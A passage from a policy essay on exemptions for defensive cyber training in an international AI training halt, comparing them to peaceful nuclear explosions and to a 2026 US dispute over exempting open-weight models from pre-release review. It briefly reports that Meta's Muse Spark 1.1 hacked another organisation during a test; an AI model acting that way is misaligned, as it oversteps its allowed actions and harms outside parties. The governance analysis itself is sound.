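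India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. India said it had kept this promise, but Canada disagreed and suspended nuclear cooperation within days. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, said the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested weapons the following year.

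The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the superpowers' own programmes had made "peaceful nuclear explosion" a respectable term, and India used it to describe its test. Article V of the treaty did not authorise the test, because India was outside the treaty and the article never let a customer own a device. An exemption for defensive cyber training could likewise give a respectable label to a state outside the halt, which could train whatever it liked and call it defensive.

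The superpowers also had to close a gap in their rules. In July 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit did not cover peaceful explosions, so either country could have tested a larger weapon by claiming it was an excavation. In 1976 they signed a second treaty that applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion. Engineers could still fire several together, for example to dig a canal, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons. If the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers, who had to be able to confirm that each explosion stayed within the limit. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

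The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had argued for an exemption for peaceful explosions until June of that year. It gave way in exchange for a clause letting a conference reconsider the question ten years after the treaty takes effect. The conference could proceed only by consensus, and the treaty's members would then have to amend it in a way that ruled out any military benefit. Several countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect have not done so, so the ten years have not begun.

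Negotiators of a training halt could copy much of this. They could follow Article V by giving states patches and the use of a hosted model, but no right to train one. They could follow the 1976 treaty by applying the same limit on exploit-writing to every model and allowing larger runs only with inspectors present. A developer would then gain no extra attacking power by calling its run defensive.

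The end of the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions is a poorer guide to how a cyber exemption would end. Governments gave up these explosions fairly easily because they were of little use. Natural gas released by the explosions was too radioactive to sell, and engineers could do most of the other jobs by ordinary means. Companies already use AI to repair thousands of software flaws, so requests for cyber licences would probably not decline without pressure from the licensing body.

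### The exemption for open-weight models

A recent American dispute concerns an exemption that depends on how a company releases its model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework, covering release but not training, under which companies would give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the government may classify the test for which models are covered, and the director of the NSA makes the decision.

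The administration showed the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it exempted open-weight models and covered closed models only if they had state-of-the-art abilities and posed national security risks, but it didn't clearly define either condition.

Officials began to reconsider almost immediately. At the meeting, they told companies that they might extend the framework to open models, Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the next day. By 13 August they expected to include open models that reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED. A Chinese account of the WIRED report, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), puts the frontier at the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class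 models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It adds that some officials feared a double standard, because businesses might avoid open models without government approval. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

The researcher Burak Oktenli defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that a test of an open model can be out of date within days, because users modify the model and connect it to new tools, while the public still thinks the government has approved it. Testing would also cost small developers too much. Open models help defenders, who can study them freely and run them without sending sensitive data to another company. Oktenli would focus testing on deployed systems, including their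 tools and network access.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that a model's risks don't disappear when its developer publishes the weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which hacked another organisation during a test, was closed, but Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, that plan alone would have let Meta skip the review for 1.2. MacCarthy accepts that users can strip the safeguards out of open models, but points out that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. He also thinks the government could keep a dangerous model from most users by acting against the platforms and cloud companies that host it.

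MacCarthy has the better argument about review before release. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards later, but it can't recall published weights, so the last check before publication matters more for an open model. Oktenli is right that testing an open model's safeguards proves little, but testers could switch the safeguards off and measure what the model can do. He also writes that capability should trigger scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with exempting a capable model because its weights are public.

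An earlier American export control had a similar gap. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, it covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not if those weights were published. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer, but not to publish it for anyone to download. The article concludes that this and other exemptions made the rule largely symbolic.

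A halt could have the same problem if its exemption depended on something a developer can easily change, such as a project's name or how it releases the model. The dispute also shows that people can cite competition with China both for and against an exemption. Oktenli says testing American open models would help China, but some experts in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) say the exemption would help China, since many of the best open models are Chinese.

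The White House began to revise its exemption within days because it didn't need anyone else's consent. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to narrow an exemption, and a government whose companies benefited from it would have little reason to agree.

### The risk of having no exemption

Refusing all licences would close these routes, but it could make the halt less likely to start or last. A government that believes it needs new models to protect its power stations may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. A defensive model that members could use would be one such benefit, especially for states that could never train their own.

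Other governments might join and then cheat. A security agency that couldn't get permission might decide it had a duty to do a secret run on unmonitored chips. Inspectors would then know nothing about the tasks, the grader or the custody of the weights, all of which they could have checked under a licence. A rival that found out would probably not believe the run was defensive. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may at some point have to weigh the danger of somebody else's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

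Licences would not stop all such cheating. The exemption would mainly bring into the open projects whose owners had little to hide. An agency that wanted a model for attack would still train it in secret, and licensed work might help to conceal this, since it would not seem suspicious for the agency's contractors to hire security specialists and buy training software.

A major attack could also end the halt. If hackers shut down hospitals in several countries, politicians would ask why their governments had forbidden the training of better defences. Governments would face this pressure even if a new model would have made no difference, as with WannaCry. A government that could not legally train defensive models in response might leave the agreement, and its companies would then resume training of every kind.

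Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt without an exemption has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and so a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If licences lowered the yearly risk to 7%, the chance of lasting ten years would rise to 48%. If licensed runs added general capability at a twentieth of the normal rate, they would add about six months' worth of ordinary progress over those ten years. Many supporters of a halt would accept that tradeoff. But if rivalry over licences raised the yearly risk to 12%, the chance of lasting ten years would fall to 28%, and the world would have the extra capability as well. No one has evidence that would settle which of these effects is larger.

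Negotiators who can't agree could borrow a compromise from the test-ban treaty. They could forbid large cyber training runs at first, but write into the halt treaty the conditions under which members could later license them. These might include measurements showing that existing models fail, a tested inspection method and a fixed yearly total for licensed training. Governments could tell their security agencies that the option existed, and no such runs would take place in the meantime. China accepted a clause of this kind in 1996, but for a technology that it could easily do without. For cyber defence, members would have to be able to meet the conditions within months, or a government under attack would ignore them.
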